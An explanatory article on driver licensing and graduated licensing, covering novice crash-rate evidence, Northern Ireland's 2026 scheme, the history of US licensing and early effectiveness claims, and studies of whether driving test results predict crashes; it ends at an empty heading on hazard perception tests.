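# Driver licensing and graduated licensing as control over who operates vehicles

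## What a driver license controls and how graduated licensing works

A driver license is official permission to drive a motor vehicle on public roads. A government agency issues it to a named person, usually after a written test and a road test. The agency can also refuse it, restrict it, suspend it for a set time or revoke it indefinitely. Graduated licensing is a newer form of this permission that gives new drivers full privileges in stages. They first drive with a qualified driver in the car, then unsupervised under restrictions, such as a limit on young passengers late at night, and finally unsupervised without those restrictions.

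Most graduated licensing systems target young drivers. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, reports in its fact sheet *Young Drivers* (2026) that 2,162 drivers aged 15 to 20 died in crashes in the United States in 2024. Weast writes in *Teenagers*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that US teenagers crash more than four times as often per mile as drivers aged 20 and older.

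### The driver, the vehicle and the road

A government that wants fewer crashes can regulate the vehicle (brakes, seat belts, inspections), the road (speed limits, barriers, junction layout) or the driver, as licensing does. Vehicle and road measures protect whoever is driving, including a car thief, but licensing rules affect only the people who obey them and those the police catch, because an ordinary car starts for anyone who has the key.

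Keeping the three apart also matters when interpreting the evidence. *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) notes that road deaths in France, Australia and Canada fell from around 25 per 100,000 people in 1978 to under 10 in 2006. Licensing was at most one of many causes, and deaths would have fallen after almost any licensing rule introduced in those years. To estimate the effect of the rule itself, researchers need a comparison group of people or places that the rule did not affect. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, a study of Queensland, Australia, compared new drivers with the state's other license holders because better roads and better-protected car occupants would help both groups.

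### Four ways a license could reduce crashes

The most obvious way licensing controls who drives is screening. The agency keeps some dangerous drivers off the road by refusing or delaying a license because of a test result or a medical or background check. Screening works only as well as these checks identify the people who would have crashed, and test results predict crashes only weakly.

A license could also work by making people prepare. Applicants practice to pass the test, and this could make them safer even if their scores did not predict crashes, but only if what they practice helps them avoid crashes later.

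Limiting exposure, meaning how much and in what conditions a person drives, can prevent crashes without improving anyone's driving. A minimum age, a waiting period before the test, and a ban on driving after midnight all limit exposure. They also reduce people's mobility and, less obviously, the amount of practice they get.

A license can also be withdrawn, which gives its holder something to lose. In Great Britain, a new driver who collects six penalty points within two years of passing the test loses the license and has to qualify again. About 10% of new drivers there are caught committing an offense in those two years and about 2% have their license revoked, according to *Novice drivers*, a 2013 review for the British transport ministry by Kinnear, Lloyd and colleagues. Any benefit from the threat would come mostly from its effect on the 98% who keep their licenses.

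A single rule often works in more than one of these ways. A compulsory six-month wait before the test gives learners time to practice and also keeps them from driving alone during that time. So a fall in crashes after a reform rarely shows which mechanism produced it. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, accept that graduated licensing reduces crashes but say it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from later licensing, from more practice or from the restrictions.

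### Crash risk in the first months alone

Licensing rules treat new drivers differently because their risk is highest when they first drive alone and then falls quickly. In *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey by Driving Experience, Age*, Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2014) linked New Jersey's licensing records to its police crash reports for all 410,230 people who began driving alone there at ages 17 to 20 between 2006 and 2009. In their first month, these drivers had 229 crashes per 10,000 licensed drivers, or about one crash for every 44 people.

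| Month of solo driving | All, ages 17 to 20 at the start | Began within a month of 17th birthday | Began at age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 256 | 204 |
| 6 | 169 | 170 | 165 |
| 12 | 140 | 139 | 137 |
| 24 | 98 | 86 | 115 |

*Police-reported crashes in that month per 10,000 licensed drivers, from Curry and colleagues.*

The overall crash rate fell by a quarter in six months and by more than half in two years. The true decline is probably a little smaller, because the licensing records did not reliably show who had moved out of the state. The rate still included drivers who had left for college in Ohio, for example, but not any crashes they had there.

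Crash rates follow much the same curve in other places. *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics During the Early Months* (Foss, Martell and colleagues, 2011) compares North Carolina, Nova Scotia and the Australian state of Victoria, and finds that crashes fell by 40% within 18 months in all three. The paper fits the curve with the formula *y = ax^b*, where *y* is the crash rate in a given month (in Victoria, the number of injury crashes), *x* is the number of months since licensing, *a* sets the height of the curve and *b* sets how fast it falls. For North Carolina *b* is −0.273. Each doubling of experience therefore multiplies the crash rate by 2^−0.273, or about 0.83, so the rate is 17% lower in month 4 than in month 2, and 17% lower again in month 8. The five doublings from month 1 to month 32 multiply the rate by 0.83^5, or about 0.39, which agrees with the observed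 fall of about 60% after three years. Psychologists find curves of this form when people practice almost any complicated task. North Carolina's drivers were already under a graduated system and those in the other two places were not, so the early peak appears with or without one.

Months are a crude measure of experience, because some people drive every day and others hardly at all. Helman and colleagues describe a survey of 911 American high-school students that used miles instead. The students reported 3.2 crashes per 10,000 miles over their first 250 miles. The rate fell to 1.8 by 500 miles and about 0.7 by 1,000. These are self-reports from a small group, but they suggest that much of the danger comes in what may be only the first few weeks of regular driving.

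The fall in police-reported crashes is well established, but it is less certain that everyday driving improves at the same pace. Researchers in Virginia put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers and recorded them from the learner period through their first year of driving alone. The combined rate of crashes and near misses did not decline over that year, according to *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, a release from NICHD, the US child-health institute that led the work. However, near misses are far more common than crashes and may follow a different trend, and 90 drivers is a very small sample compared with the hundreds of thousands in the state records.

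It is also unclear what people learn. In North Carolina, some kinds of crash declined quickly: those that involved turning left, pulling out of a driveway or parking lot, running off the road to the right, or overturning. Rear-end crashes declined slowly. Foss and colleagues were surprised that teenagers who had already driven under supervision for 12 months were still learning apparently simple maneuvers so rapidly.

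### Youth and inexperience

Most new drivers are young, so it is hard to separate the effects of youth and inexperience on their crashes. New Jersey is an unusually good place to try because it was the only state that applied its full set of restrictions to every new driver under 21. New drivers aged 17 and 18 therefore faced the same rules.

Inexperience and youth both add to crash risk. Among people who had just turned 18, those with a full year of solo driving had 141 crashes per 10,000 drivers in the month, a third fewer than the 212 among those in their first month. Among drivers in their first month of solo driving, those who started as soon as they turned 17 had 256 crashes per 10,000, while those who started at 20 had 169. By the sixth month the rates were 170 and 161, so the advantage of starting later had nearly gone.

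Helman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies, finding that age has an independent effect on crash risk but experience has a larger one. Crash rates also fall as older beginners gain experience. In Nova Scotia, the crash rate fell between the first month and the sixth by 33% among all new drivers and by 27% among those aged 20 and over.

One weakness of these comparisons is that people choose when to get a license. Someone who waits until 19 may have less money, less access to a car or less need for one, and so may drive less. In most places, the rules also differ by age. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied 136,643 people in Ohio, where applicants aged 18 and over are exempt from both the graduated rules and compulsory driver training. Drivers who got their license at 18 crashed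 more than those who got it at 16 or 17. The Ohio figures show that being a year or two older does not always make up for missing training and restrictions, or for whatever else sets late applicants apart, but they do not show that being older makes a beginner a worse driver.

### Why supervised learners crash so rarely

The curve's peak follows months of learning in which beginners hardly crash, even though they are at their least skilled. *Accident involvement among learner drivers* (Gregersen, Nyberg and Berg, 2003) found that Swedish police recorded 444 injury crashes during practice driving from 1994 to 2000, against 13,657 in drivers' first two years with a license. Part of the gap is because learners drive less. But the "accident risk", which accounts for the amount of driving, was still 10 times higher after licensing than during practice. The Virginia teenagers were eight times more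 likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months after licensing than in their last three months as learners.

Simons-Morton and Ehsani explain this mainly by the role of the supervising parent, who picks the route, hour and weather, watches for trouble, and discourages showing off just by being there. This hides what the learner cannot yet do. Most people learn to steer, brake and turn reasonably well in only about six hours. Learning to judge the speed of an oncoming car, or to stay focused on the road despite distractions in the back seat, takes far longer, and a supervisor who does some of the judging and watching may never notice that the learner lacks these skills.

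Helman and colleagues also note that the crash rate of learners in Nova Scotia stayed flat over two years of practice. If growing skill kept learners safe, their rate should have fallen as they practiced. A rate that stays low and flat seems more likely to result from supervision.

A publication of the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, describes the dilemma this creates for licensing agencies. Beginners need a good deal of independent driving to become safe, but the more of it they do as beginners, the more risk they run. Graduated licensing is an attempt to spread out that risk. Once beginners drive without a supervisor, the law still imposes some of the restrictions that the supervisor used to impose.

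### Three crash rates

A crash rate is usually the number of crashes divided by the number of people in an age group, the number of licensed drivers or the distance driven, and the choice of divisor can reverse a finding. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths in Relation to Driver Age* reports rates using all three. Suppose a town has 1,000 people aged 17 and adopts a rule that makes licenses harder to get.

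| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers aged 17 | 800 | 500 |
| Miles each of them drives in a year | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Crashes in a year | 80 | 50 |
| **Crashes per 1,000 people** | 80 | 50 |
| **Crashes per 1,000 licensed drivers** | 100 | 100 |
| **Crashes per million miles** | 20 | 25 |

*Invented figures.*

The rule has prevented 30 crashes a year, but the average license holder is as likely to crash as before, and the crash rate per mile has risen, perhaps because drivers now get less practice. The rate per person is the right measure of whether fewer teenagers will end up in hospital. Judging whether the rule produces better drivers requires the rate per mile, and even that will mislead if the miles teenagers still drive are harder or easier than before.

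Something similar happened in Great Britain after Parliament passed the law on revoking new drivers' licenses. Kinnear and colleagues found that crashes in the affected age group fell but crashes per licensed driver rose, as fewer 17- and 18-year-olds were getting licenses. They concluded that any safety benefit came mainly from deterring people from driving, rather than from better behavior by those who drove.

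New drivers in New Jersey may apply for a full license after a year, but they do not get one automatically. In month 13, drivers who had just received a full license had 158 crashes per 10,000 drivers, compared with 127 for those still under restrictions. Curry and colleagues checked whether the first group had always been riskier, and found that its crash rate jumped only in the month the drivers changed licenses. But they had no data on miles driven or time of day, so it is unclear whether these drivers drove worse once the restrictions ended or drove more, and later at night.

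### The three stages in Northern Ireland

New Zealand introduced the first full graduated licensing system in 1987. North America followed in the 1990s. No US state had such a system in 1995, 17 had one by 1999, and every state now has at least some elements of one. In Australia, Queensland began its version on 1 July 1999 and replaced it with a new one on 1 July 2007.

Northern Ireland is among the latest places to adopt graduated licensing. Its legislature passed the underlying law in 2016 but approved the regulations setting a start date only on 23 June 2026, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026). The scheme began on 1 October 2026. It covers new learners of every age, although the stated reason for it concerns young drivers. Those aged 17 to 23 hold 8% of licenses but account for 24% of fatal or serious collisions,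 according to the department's *Graduated Driver Licensing*, a set of questions and answers for the public. This comparison is per license, so it doesn't adjust for distance driven. It also groups 17-year-olds in their first week of driving alone with 23-year-olds who have six years' practice.

The first stage is supervised driving on a learner permit, which Northern Ireland calls a provisional license. People can normally hold one for a car from their 17th birthday. Learners must wait at least six months before taking the practical test, so someone whose permit starts on 1 October 2026 can take it on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, according to the government website nidirect. They must also pass a theory test and complete a Programme of Training, which they record in a logbook, normally on a phone app that costs £17. An approved instructor or the supervising driver signs off each module.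 The logbook is linked to the test-booking system, and a learner cannot book until every part is complete. The published conditions include no minimum number of driving hours, whereas Queensland requires 100 and Victoria 120. People who receive Carer's Allowance, a benefit for those who look after someone, may skip the six-month wait because the person they care for may need a driver soon, but they still have to complete the logbook.

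A driver who passes the test enters the restricted stage, which lasts two years. The driver must display an R plate (for "restricted") throughout, with a blue letter on white for the first six months and a white letter on blue for the other 18. During the first six months, a driver under 24 may carry no more than one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Immediate family members do not count toward the limit, and it does not apply if the front passenger is at least 21 and has held a full license for three years. Carrying a passenger against the rule, or driving without the plate, can bring a fine of £1,000 and three penalty points. A driver who reaches six points within the two years, which takes only two such offenses, loses the license and must take a new test.

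In the third stage the plate comes off and the driver has a full license with no special conditions.

Of the four ways a license could reduce crashes, Northern Ireland's scheme relies mostly on preparation. Screening barely changes. The test gains a longer section of independent driving and the use of a satellite navigation device from 1 April 2027, but the standard for passing stays the same. The limits on exposure are light. Northern Ireland lets a 17-year-old drive alone all night, whereas New Jersey bars its new drivers from driving between 11:01 p.m. and 4:59 a.m. and limits them to one passenger at any hour unless a parent is in the car. Northern Ireland has also dropped its 45 mph speed limit for learners and new drivers. The police have powers to enforce the rules, but the department expects parents and young people themselves to do most of the enforcement.

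Few people have reached the restricted stage yet. Anyone whose permit began before 1 October 2026 and who passes the test by 31 March 2027 stays under the old rules, with an amber plate and a 45 mph limit for 12 months. Until April, the new restrictions on car drivers apply only to those who started after 1 October, were exempt from the six-month wait and have already passed. Crash figures that could test the scheme will therefore not be available for some years.

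## How licensing and driving tests spread, and what early comparisons found

Every US state now tests an applicant's eyesight, knowledge of traffic law and driving before issuing a first license, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Licensing*. The states took more than half a century to reach this point, and for much of that time many of them licensed drivers without testing them. Massachusetts and Missouri were the first to license drivers, in 1903, but Massachusetts did not test all its new drivers until 1920, and Missouri did not begin testing until 1952. South Dakota was the last state to pass a license law, in 1954, and the last to require a test, in 1959.

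These dates come from *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), the agency's table DL-230. Tallying its entries shows how far tests lagged behind licenses.

| End of year | Jurisdictions with a license law | Jurisdictions with a driver examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 10 | 2 |
| 1920 | 15 | 6 |
| 1930 | 24 | 15 |
| 1940 | 46 | 35 |
| 1950 | 50 | 44 |
| 1960 | 51 | 51 |

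*Out of 51: the 50 present-day states and the District of Columbia. Counted from table DL-230.*

Only 11 of the 51 jurisdictions introduced the license and the test in the same year. The median gap was five years, and 19 jurisdictions waited more than ten. In 1930, 22 of the 48 states required a license and 13 required a test. Popular histories, such as Jalopnik's *It Took Over 50 Years For Driver's Licenses To Become Mandatory*, give the figures as 24 and 15, but those counts include the District of Columbia and Hawaii, which was then a territory.

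Some of the individual dates are doubtful. The table has North Carolina starting both licenses and examinations in 1935, but the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Driver's Licensing Began* describes a license that at first required only the applicant's word that he was experienced and careful, with examinations from 1948. The table gives 1910 for Maryland, but the state's motor vehicle commissioner, in a statement printed in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Uniform Traffic Laws* in the early 1930s, said that the oral, eye and driving tests were only 12 years old. The table can also be too late. The Utah Highway Patrol's *DL Law* describes officers riding with applicants in traffic by 1934, two years before the table's date. These doubts don't change the general pattern, but they matter when comparing deaths before and after a test began.

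### Why paid drivers took the first tests

Some cities acted before any state did. Chicago introduced an 18-question examination for drivers in 1899, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Driver's License Used to Say Who Can Drive*. States often began by testing chauffeurs, people who drove for a living. Massachusetts examined chauffeurs from 1907 and all other drivers from 1920. New York passed a chauffeur law in 1910, required all drivers in New York City to have a license from 1917, and extended that requirement to the whole state in 1924.

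Driving for pay was a trade, and governments were used to licensing trades. States already licensed doctors, plumbers, barbers and horseshoers, and courts tended to accept this as a way to protect the public. Cities had long argued over licenses for the drivers of horse-drawn cabs. Licensing chauffeurs extended a familiar practice, but requiring private citizens to have a license to drive their own cars was new.

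Private owners were also better able to resist regulation. Early cars were expensive, so most owners were rich, and they had organized clubs. California's first statewide law, in 1905, required chauffeurs to register and wear a badge. The secretary of state, Charles Curry, interpreted "chauffeurs" to include owners who drove themselves. Automobile clubs sent representatives to Sacramento, and Curry abandoned that interpretation within days.

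Queensland, Australia, began issuing licenses in 1910 after its first recorded road death, and police began testing drivers the next year, but the law did not require private citizens to hold a license until 1922, according to *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022).

### What the Uniform Vehicle Code proposed

By the 1920s a driver could cross several states in a day and meet different rules in each. In 1924 US Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover called a National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which brought together officials, insurers, car makers and motoring clubs. It drafted four model laws for the states to copy, called the Uniform Vehicle Code. One of them, the *Uniform Motor Vehicle Operators' and Chauffeurs' License Act*, was finalized in August 1926 and contains much of what a driver license still involves.

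The minimum age was 16, or 18 for a chauffeur and 21 for the driver of a bus or taxi. An applicant under 18 needed the signature of a parent or guardian, or of an employer if there was neither. The minimum for school bus drivers was only 18, because in rural areas an older pupil often drove the bus and picked up the younger ones. Stark (1929) conceded in *Licensing Operators and Chauffeurs*, the Conference's official notes on the act, that any age limit is arbitrary and will exclude some competent drivers while admitting some incompetent ones.

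The act offered beginners a learner permit, called an instruction permit, which let them practice on public roads with a licensed driver in the next seat and nobody else in the vehicle. The permit lasted 60 days, which set a maximum length for the learner stage, whereas Northern Ireland now sets a minimum. The drafters evidently thought of practice as something to finish before the test. A 16-year-old who passed could drive anywhere, at any hour, with any passengers.

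The state motor vehicle department had to examine every new applicant's physical and mental fitness to drive safely, and could inquire into nothing else except the act's list of disqualifications. The act barred habitual drunkards, drug addicts, people a court had found insane and had not since restored to competency, and anyone who could not understand road signs in English. It left decisions about physical disability to the department. Stark explained that many people missing an arm or a leg seemed to make up for it by being more alert.

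The act let each department decide what to test. By the early 1930s a typical examination covered road signs and traffic law. Where there was a road test, it typically covered starting, stopping, backing and turning around.

The department also had wide powers to take a license away. It had to revoke the license of anyone convicted of manslaughter with a vehicle, drunk driving, leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt, or three charges of reckless driving within a year. It could suspend a license at once, without a conviction or a hearing, if it had reason to believe that the holder was incompetent or habitually reckless, though the driver could then demand a hearing in his home county. Almost all these grounds concerned driving, but states later added many that did not. After a revocation, a driver had to wait at least a year for another license. According to Stark, this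 fixed minimum would protect the commissioner from pressure to let offenders off early.

Stark describes the license as proof of knowledge and ability, "not merely a registration of the operator". Many states had only registration, and some Midwestern politicians preferred to list everyone and then suspend the bad drivers. In *Shall We Go All the Way?*, a pair of speeches, the Conference's director, Barber (1928), replied that suspending people after they had caused a crash was too late to prevent it.

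### Why existing drivers did not have to take the test

The Conference exempted people who were already driving from this principle. In a state with no earlier license law, the act let people get a license without a test if they applied within the first three months and showed that they had driven satisfactorily in the state for at least a year. In a state that already issued licenses, the department could exchange an old license for a new one.

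Stark explains that testing people who had driven safely for years would be a hardship and would cause "much resentment", and that even a simple examination would be a great burden and expense for the state. The last point is easy to believe, since about 35 million Americans were driving in 1931, by the Conference's estimate, and many states had only a small office to deal with them.

Safety was another argument, though Stark gives it little emphasis. A test for new drivers covers those with the highest risk, and a year on the road is some evidence of competence, though weak, because most bad drivers also get through a given year without a serious crash. The department decided what counted as "satisfactory" evidence, and in North Carolina the applicant's own word was enough.

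The exemption also slows any reduction in deaths that a test could bring. If 5% of a state's drivers are new each year, only about a fifth of its drivers will have taken the test after four years, whereas the state can suspend anyone's license from the start. So any large fall in deaths soon after a license law took effect more likely came from suspensions, policing or something unrelated than from the test.

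### How the states came to accept licensing

Iowa, for example, was slow to accept the case for licensing drivers. The state registered cars from 1904, but, as *The Administration of the Driver's License Law in Iowa* (1942) observes, nobody thought of asking whether the owner knew how to drive. From 1911, Iowa could suspend a car's registration when its driver was convicted of drunk driving or of leaving the scene of an injury crash. This penalty controlled drivers only through the vehicle, so it did little about a person who could borrow another car.

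Bills to license all drivers failed in 1921 and 1923. In 1927 the state senate rejected a near copy of the uniform act by 21 votes to 16. In 1929 the senate passed a bill, but it died in a house committee. The law passed in 1931, by 37 to 6 in the senate and 81 to 16 in the house, with the three-month exemption for experienced drivers. It also lowered the minimum age to 15 and let 14-year-olds drive to school.

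The concession on age answered a common complaint from farming districts, where children drove themselves to school. Other opponents objected to the fee, to the power a motor vehicle commissioner would hold, and to the test itself, which they said did not guarantee safe driving afterward. Some feared that licensing would discourage people from buying cars. The Conference replied that car registrations had generally grown faster in states with license laws.

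The public seems to have wanted strict driving tests before some legislatures required any test. In a 1939 Gallup poll, 87% favored strict driving tests with regular physical and mental examinations, when 16 of the 51 jurisdictions had no compulsory test. Many Utah motorists, however, ignored their state's licensing law through the 1930s and 1940s. One woman stopped for a traffic violation told the patrolman that he could not give her a ticket because she did not have a license.

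### How many applicants failed

Massachusetts was the campaigners' favorite example. Baker's February 1933 article, *Protecting Our Highways by Licensing Our Drivers*, reported that Massachusetts examiners had at times failed as many as 25% of applicants on the first attempt, but that the state ultimately refused 3% or fewer. Barber gave almost the same range for several eastern states. According to the Conference, about half of those who failed did not know the traffic laws well enough, and the rest could not handle a car with reasonable safety.

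Of every 1,000 applicants, perhaps 250 failed at first and 30 never passed, so the test screened out few people. It had a larger effect on the other 220 who failed at first, most of whom practiced or studied before trying again. An unknown number of people never applied because they expected to fail, and some who passed at the first attempt must have prepared harder because there was a test. Campaigners made all of these arguments at the time. Barber also admitted that some of the most skillful drivers were dangerous, and a test of skill would not identify them.

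The medical part of the test excluded more people than one might expect from these percentages. New Jersey's commissioner said the state had turned away 4,832 applicants in one year because they had less than 30% of normal vision.

By the early 1930s, Massachusetts was also suspending or revoking more licenses each year than it had fatal and injury crashes, though not always because of a crash. Baker thought withdrawing licenses mattered as much as the test. He argued that licenses issued without an examination and almost never withdrawn would not make anyone more careful.

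### The National Safety Council's 31%

Baker was an engineer at the National Safety Council, a private safety organization, and his article contains the best-known early estimate of the effect of license laws. The Council compared deaths in states that tested new drivers under a strong central authority with deaths in states that had no such law. By 1931, deaths in the first group were 31% lower than if they had grown at the second group's rate. The difference had been 20% at the end of 1926 and 29% at the end of 1929.

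The estimated benefit is 1 − *L*/*N*, where *L* is the factor by which deaths grew in the states with tests and *N* is the factor by which they grew in the states without. A result of 31% means that *L* was 0.69 times *N*, so if deaths had tripled in the states without tests, they would have slightly more than doubled in the states with them. Deaths still rose in the states with tests, but more slowly than in the others.

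Using the other states as a comparison group was better than just pointing to a low death rate in Massachusetts. But the comparison is valid only if, without the laws, deaths would have grown by the same proportion in both groups, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

One problem is the dates when states began testing drivers. Barber described an earlier version of the study, which used census figures for 1916 to 1926 from 32 states. The seven with tests were California, Connecticut, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania, and their death rates were between 4% and 31% lower than expected "since the passage of such laws". But if table DL-230 is right, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey were testing drivers before 1916, and California did not begin until 1927. That leaves only Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania with figures from both before and after,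 and the two largest, New York and Pennsylvania, did not start until 1924. The Council may have counted from some other date, such as when a central department took over enforcement, and Maryland's date is doubtful. Still, it is hard to see how the Council could have made a proper before-and-after comparison for most of these states.

The seven states were also unusual in that all but California were in the Northeast, where cities were large and cars had arrived early. Barber himself said that the Northeast had been dealing with traffic the longest, and that the South had fewer large cities and fewer good roads. The Conference's figures for three regions show how much these differences could matter.

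| States | Registered vehicles | Deaths | Deaths per registered vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, with standard license laws | +222% | +128.5% | −29% |
| Midwest, with weaker laws or none | +157% | +216% | +23% |
| South, with no license laws | +229% | +403% | +53% |

*Change from 1920 to 1931. Growth in vehicles and deaths from the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety; the last column follows from those two.*

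Under the Council's formula, deaths in the Northeast were 28% lower than they would have been at the Midwest's rate of growth and 55% lower than at the South's, so the result depends heavily on the comparison group. Deaths in the Midwest were also 37% lower than they would have been at the South's rate. That is a bigger difference than the one the Council credited to licensing, even though few of those Midwestern states tested any drivers for most of the period.

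The licensing states compare better in the last column, which allows for the number of vehicles. The Northeast's advantage over the Midwest is larger there, so a slower spread of cars cannot explain it. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Ways and Means to Traffic Safety* (1930) records that the Secretary of Commerce, Robert Lamont, used similar figures that year to tell the Conference's third meeting that the northeastern measures "accomplish real results".

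The number of registered vehicles is a poor measure of exposure, though. In Iowa it rose by 19% between 1925 and 1930, but gasoline use rose by 83% and deaths by 137%. The state was paving and graveling its roads, and people were driving each car farther and faster. If this happened more in the rural Midwest and South than in the Northeast, deaths per vehicle would have diverged with or without driving tests. Baker pointed out that gasoline use grew more in heavily urban states than in rural ones in 1931, which would favor his case, but the study covered 15 years.

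Iowa's own record after it adopted licensing is not encouraging either. Between 1930 and 1935, deaths fell by 7% while gasoline use fell by 21%, so deaths per gallon rose by more than a sixth. This does not prove that licensing failed, because it is one state during the Depression and most of its drivers were exempt from the test. But it shows how easily someone choosing a different state and measure could have reached the opposite conclusion.

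The difference grew from 20% to 29% to 31%, which could mean, as Baker thought, that the benefit built up as more drivers took the test. But it could also have grown if licensing had no effect and deaths in the two groups of states were following different trends. The difference had also almost stopped growing. From 1929 to 1931, deaths rose by 6.5% in 12 states with license laws and by 7.3% nationally.

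Even if the laws did reduce deaths, the study cannot separate the effect of testing from the effects of other measures. States with tests usually also had a central motor vehicle department, records of each driver's offenses and the power to suspend licenses. In 1927 William Cox, an engineer whose work Barber cites, built a formula that predicted a city's accident hazard from its population, street mileage and other features, and checked it against insurance claims. Cities in states with modern motor laws had at least 25% less hazard than other cities. The formula accounts for some of the differences between places, but "modern motor laws" again covers all these measures together. Comparing states that licensed without testing to states that did not license at all would have helped, but the Conference put Missouri, which had licensed drivers since 1903 without testing them, in the same group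 as Illinois, which had no license law.

Keeping failed applicants off the road also seems unlikely to have had so large an effect. Even if every driver in a state had taken the test and the 3% who never passed would otherwise have driven, that 3% would have had to cause deaths at more than 14 times the rate of everyone else for their absence alone to cut deaths by 31%. In fact, most drivers had not taken the test. Most of a 31% reduction would have to come from better preparation, people who never applied, or fear of losing the license, and the Council had no separate evidence on any of these.

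The people who produced the estimate wanted the laws to pass. The National Safety Council helped organize and finance the Conference, and Sidney Williams, who summarized the study for the Council, was also a consultant on the uniform act. The Conference then told legislators that the 31% difference would "prove the efficacy" of licensing, and newspapers made similar claims. *The Proof of the Pudding*, a Utah editorial, used Council figures to argue that tests in every state would have saved 1,700 lives in 1930. *Drivers License Law of Vital Importance*, another Utah newspaper item, cited a later insurance company report that deaths in 1934 had risen by 9% in states with license laws and 16% in the others. That comparison also does not account for other differences between the states.

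No modern researcher appears to have reanalyzed the Council's data. The northeastern states probably had a better record than the growth in their traffic would suggest, and licensing may well have contributed. But the 31% figure is an estimate of how much the records of two groups of states had diverged, and nobody knows how much of that difference the driving test caused.

### Europe and Britain's 1935 test

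France and Germany required drivers to prove their competence earlier than most US states did. From 1893, the Paris police required drivers to hold a certificate of competence, and a decree of 1899 extended the requirement to the rest of France. In Germany, the Baden authorities gave Karl Benz written permission in 1888 to drive his motor car on public roads, and a national law of 1909 set common rules for licensing drivers.

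Britain's approach was closer to Missouri's. Under the Motor Car Act 1903, drivers needed a license from the start of 1904, but local councils issued one to any applicant of 17 or over who paid five shillings. Britain had no general driving test until the Road Traffic Act 1934 made one compulsory from 1 June 1935 for people who had started driving on or after 1 April 1934. Those who had started earlier were exempt, much as in the American model law.

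Road deaths in Great Britain fell 11%, from 7,343 in 1934 to 6,502 in 1935. The driving test can explain little of this, because it applied for only seven months of 1935 and only to the newest drivers. A 30 mph speed limit for built-up areas had also come into force that March, and it applied to every driver on those roads.

Britain later suspended driving tests twice, but a simple count of crashes from either period cannot isolate the effect of the suspension, because fuel rationing also changed how much people drove. During the first suspension, from 1939 to 1946, rationing took many cars off the road, and the wartime blackout made driving at night much more dangerous. The second, from November 1956 to April 1957, followed the Suez crisis, when fuel was short again and driving examiners helped to administer the rationing. Learners could drive without a supervisor during those months.

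## Whether test results predict who will crash

Comparisons of states cannot separate the effect of the driving test from other differences between them. Following individual test-takers is a more direct way to find out whether people who do badly crash more. But SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, points out that researchers cannot compare the crash risk of people who pass with that of people who fail, because people who fail are not allowed to drive alone.

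Researchers have found several ways around this. They compare drivers who passed on the first attempt with those who needed several, or drivers who passed with few faults with those who had many. They look at what happened to crashes when an agency changed its test. They also study existing drivers, mostly older ones, who must take a test to keep their license.

None of these methods fully solves the problem. Any comparison among people who passed leaves out the applicants who never met the standard, and they may well be the most dangerous. So even if scores are only weakly linked to crashes among license holders, the link could be stronger among all applicants.

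### Failed attempts and minor faults

In *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test*, Boufous and colleagues (2011) linked the test records of 20,822 drivers in New South Wales, Australia, to police crash reports. The drivers were aged 17 to 24 and in their first year of driving alone. After adjustment for background, behavior and how they had learned to drive, those who had failed the road test at least four times were 1.79 times as likely to crash as those who had passed on their first attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.20 to 2.65, so the size of the extra risk is uncertain.

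So the road test does identify some higher-risk drivers, but very few. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), a research report for US licensing agencies, cites the same Australian study as finding that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts. People with four or more failures must therefore be fewer than 3% of new drivers. Even at 1.79 times the usual risk, they would account for at most about 5% of new drivers' crashes.

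British examiners record every minor fault, and for many years a candidate could pass with up to 15 of them. SWOV describes two studies that used these score sheets. Baughan and Sexton found that people who passed with some minor faults crashed no more over the first six months than people who passed with none. A later study found slightly more crashes among people with many minor faults, but the researchers attributed this to those people driving more.

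Drivers who pass the same test can still differ in their risk of crashing. Walshe and colleagues studied Ohio drivers who had all passed the state's examination, and those licensed at 18 crashed more than those licensed younger.

### Longer and harder tests

In the 1990s, California tried a more demanding road test of about 25 minutes in place of one that took 10 to 15. *Driver License Testing of Young Novice Drivers* (Haire, Williams and colleagues, 2011) reports that initial research found no reduction in crashes, though a harder test should reduce them if testing screens out dangerous drivers.

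Haire and colleagues also tried to find out whether states with harder tests had safer teenage drivers. They could not get far, because nearly all US tests were easy and only about a quarter of the 51 jurisdictions had actual records of how many people failed. Of the seven states where they surveyed teenagers, Minnesota and West Virginia appeared to have the hardest tests, since about a third of the teenagers surveyed there had failed the road test. To allow for differences in roads and traffic, the researchers divided the number of drivers aged 15 to 17 in fatal crashes per 100,000 people of that age by the same rate for ages 25 to 59. West Virginia had the lowest ratio of the seven, at 1.01, and Minnesota had the second highest, at 1.81.

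A high failure rate may reflect a lack of preparation rather than a hard test. In Minnesota, 26% of the teenagers said they had spent no time preparing for the written test, compared with 4% to 12% in the other states.

Written tests of traffic law have an especially poor record. A review that Haire and colleagues cite estimated the tests' effect on crashes at exactly zero. When Britain introduced a theory test in the 1990s, new drivers' attitudes and behavior improved somewhat, but their crash risk did not fall.

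In the late 1990s, South Australia let new drivers choose between a single road test and an assessment of each skill during training. The two groups had about the same crash record in their first year. Because drivers chose their own route, however, differences between the groups could have masked a difference between the tests.

### Hazard perception tests

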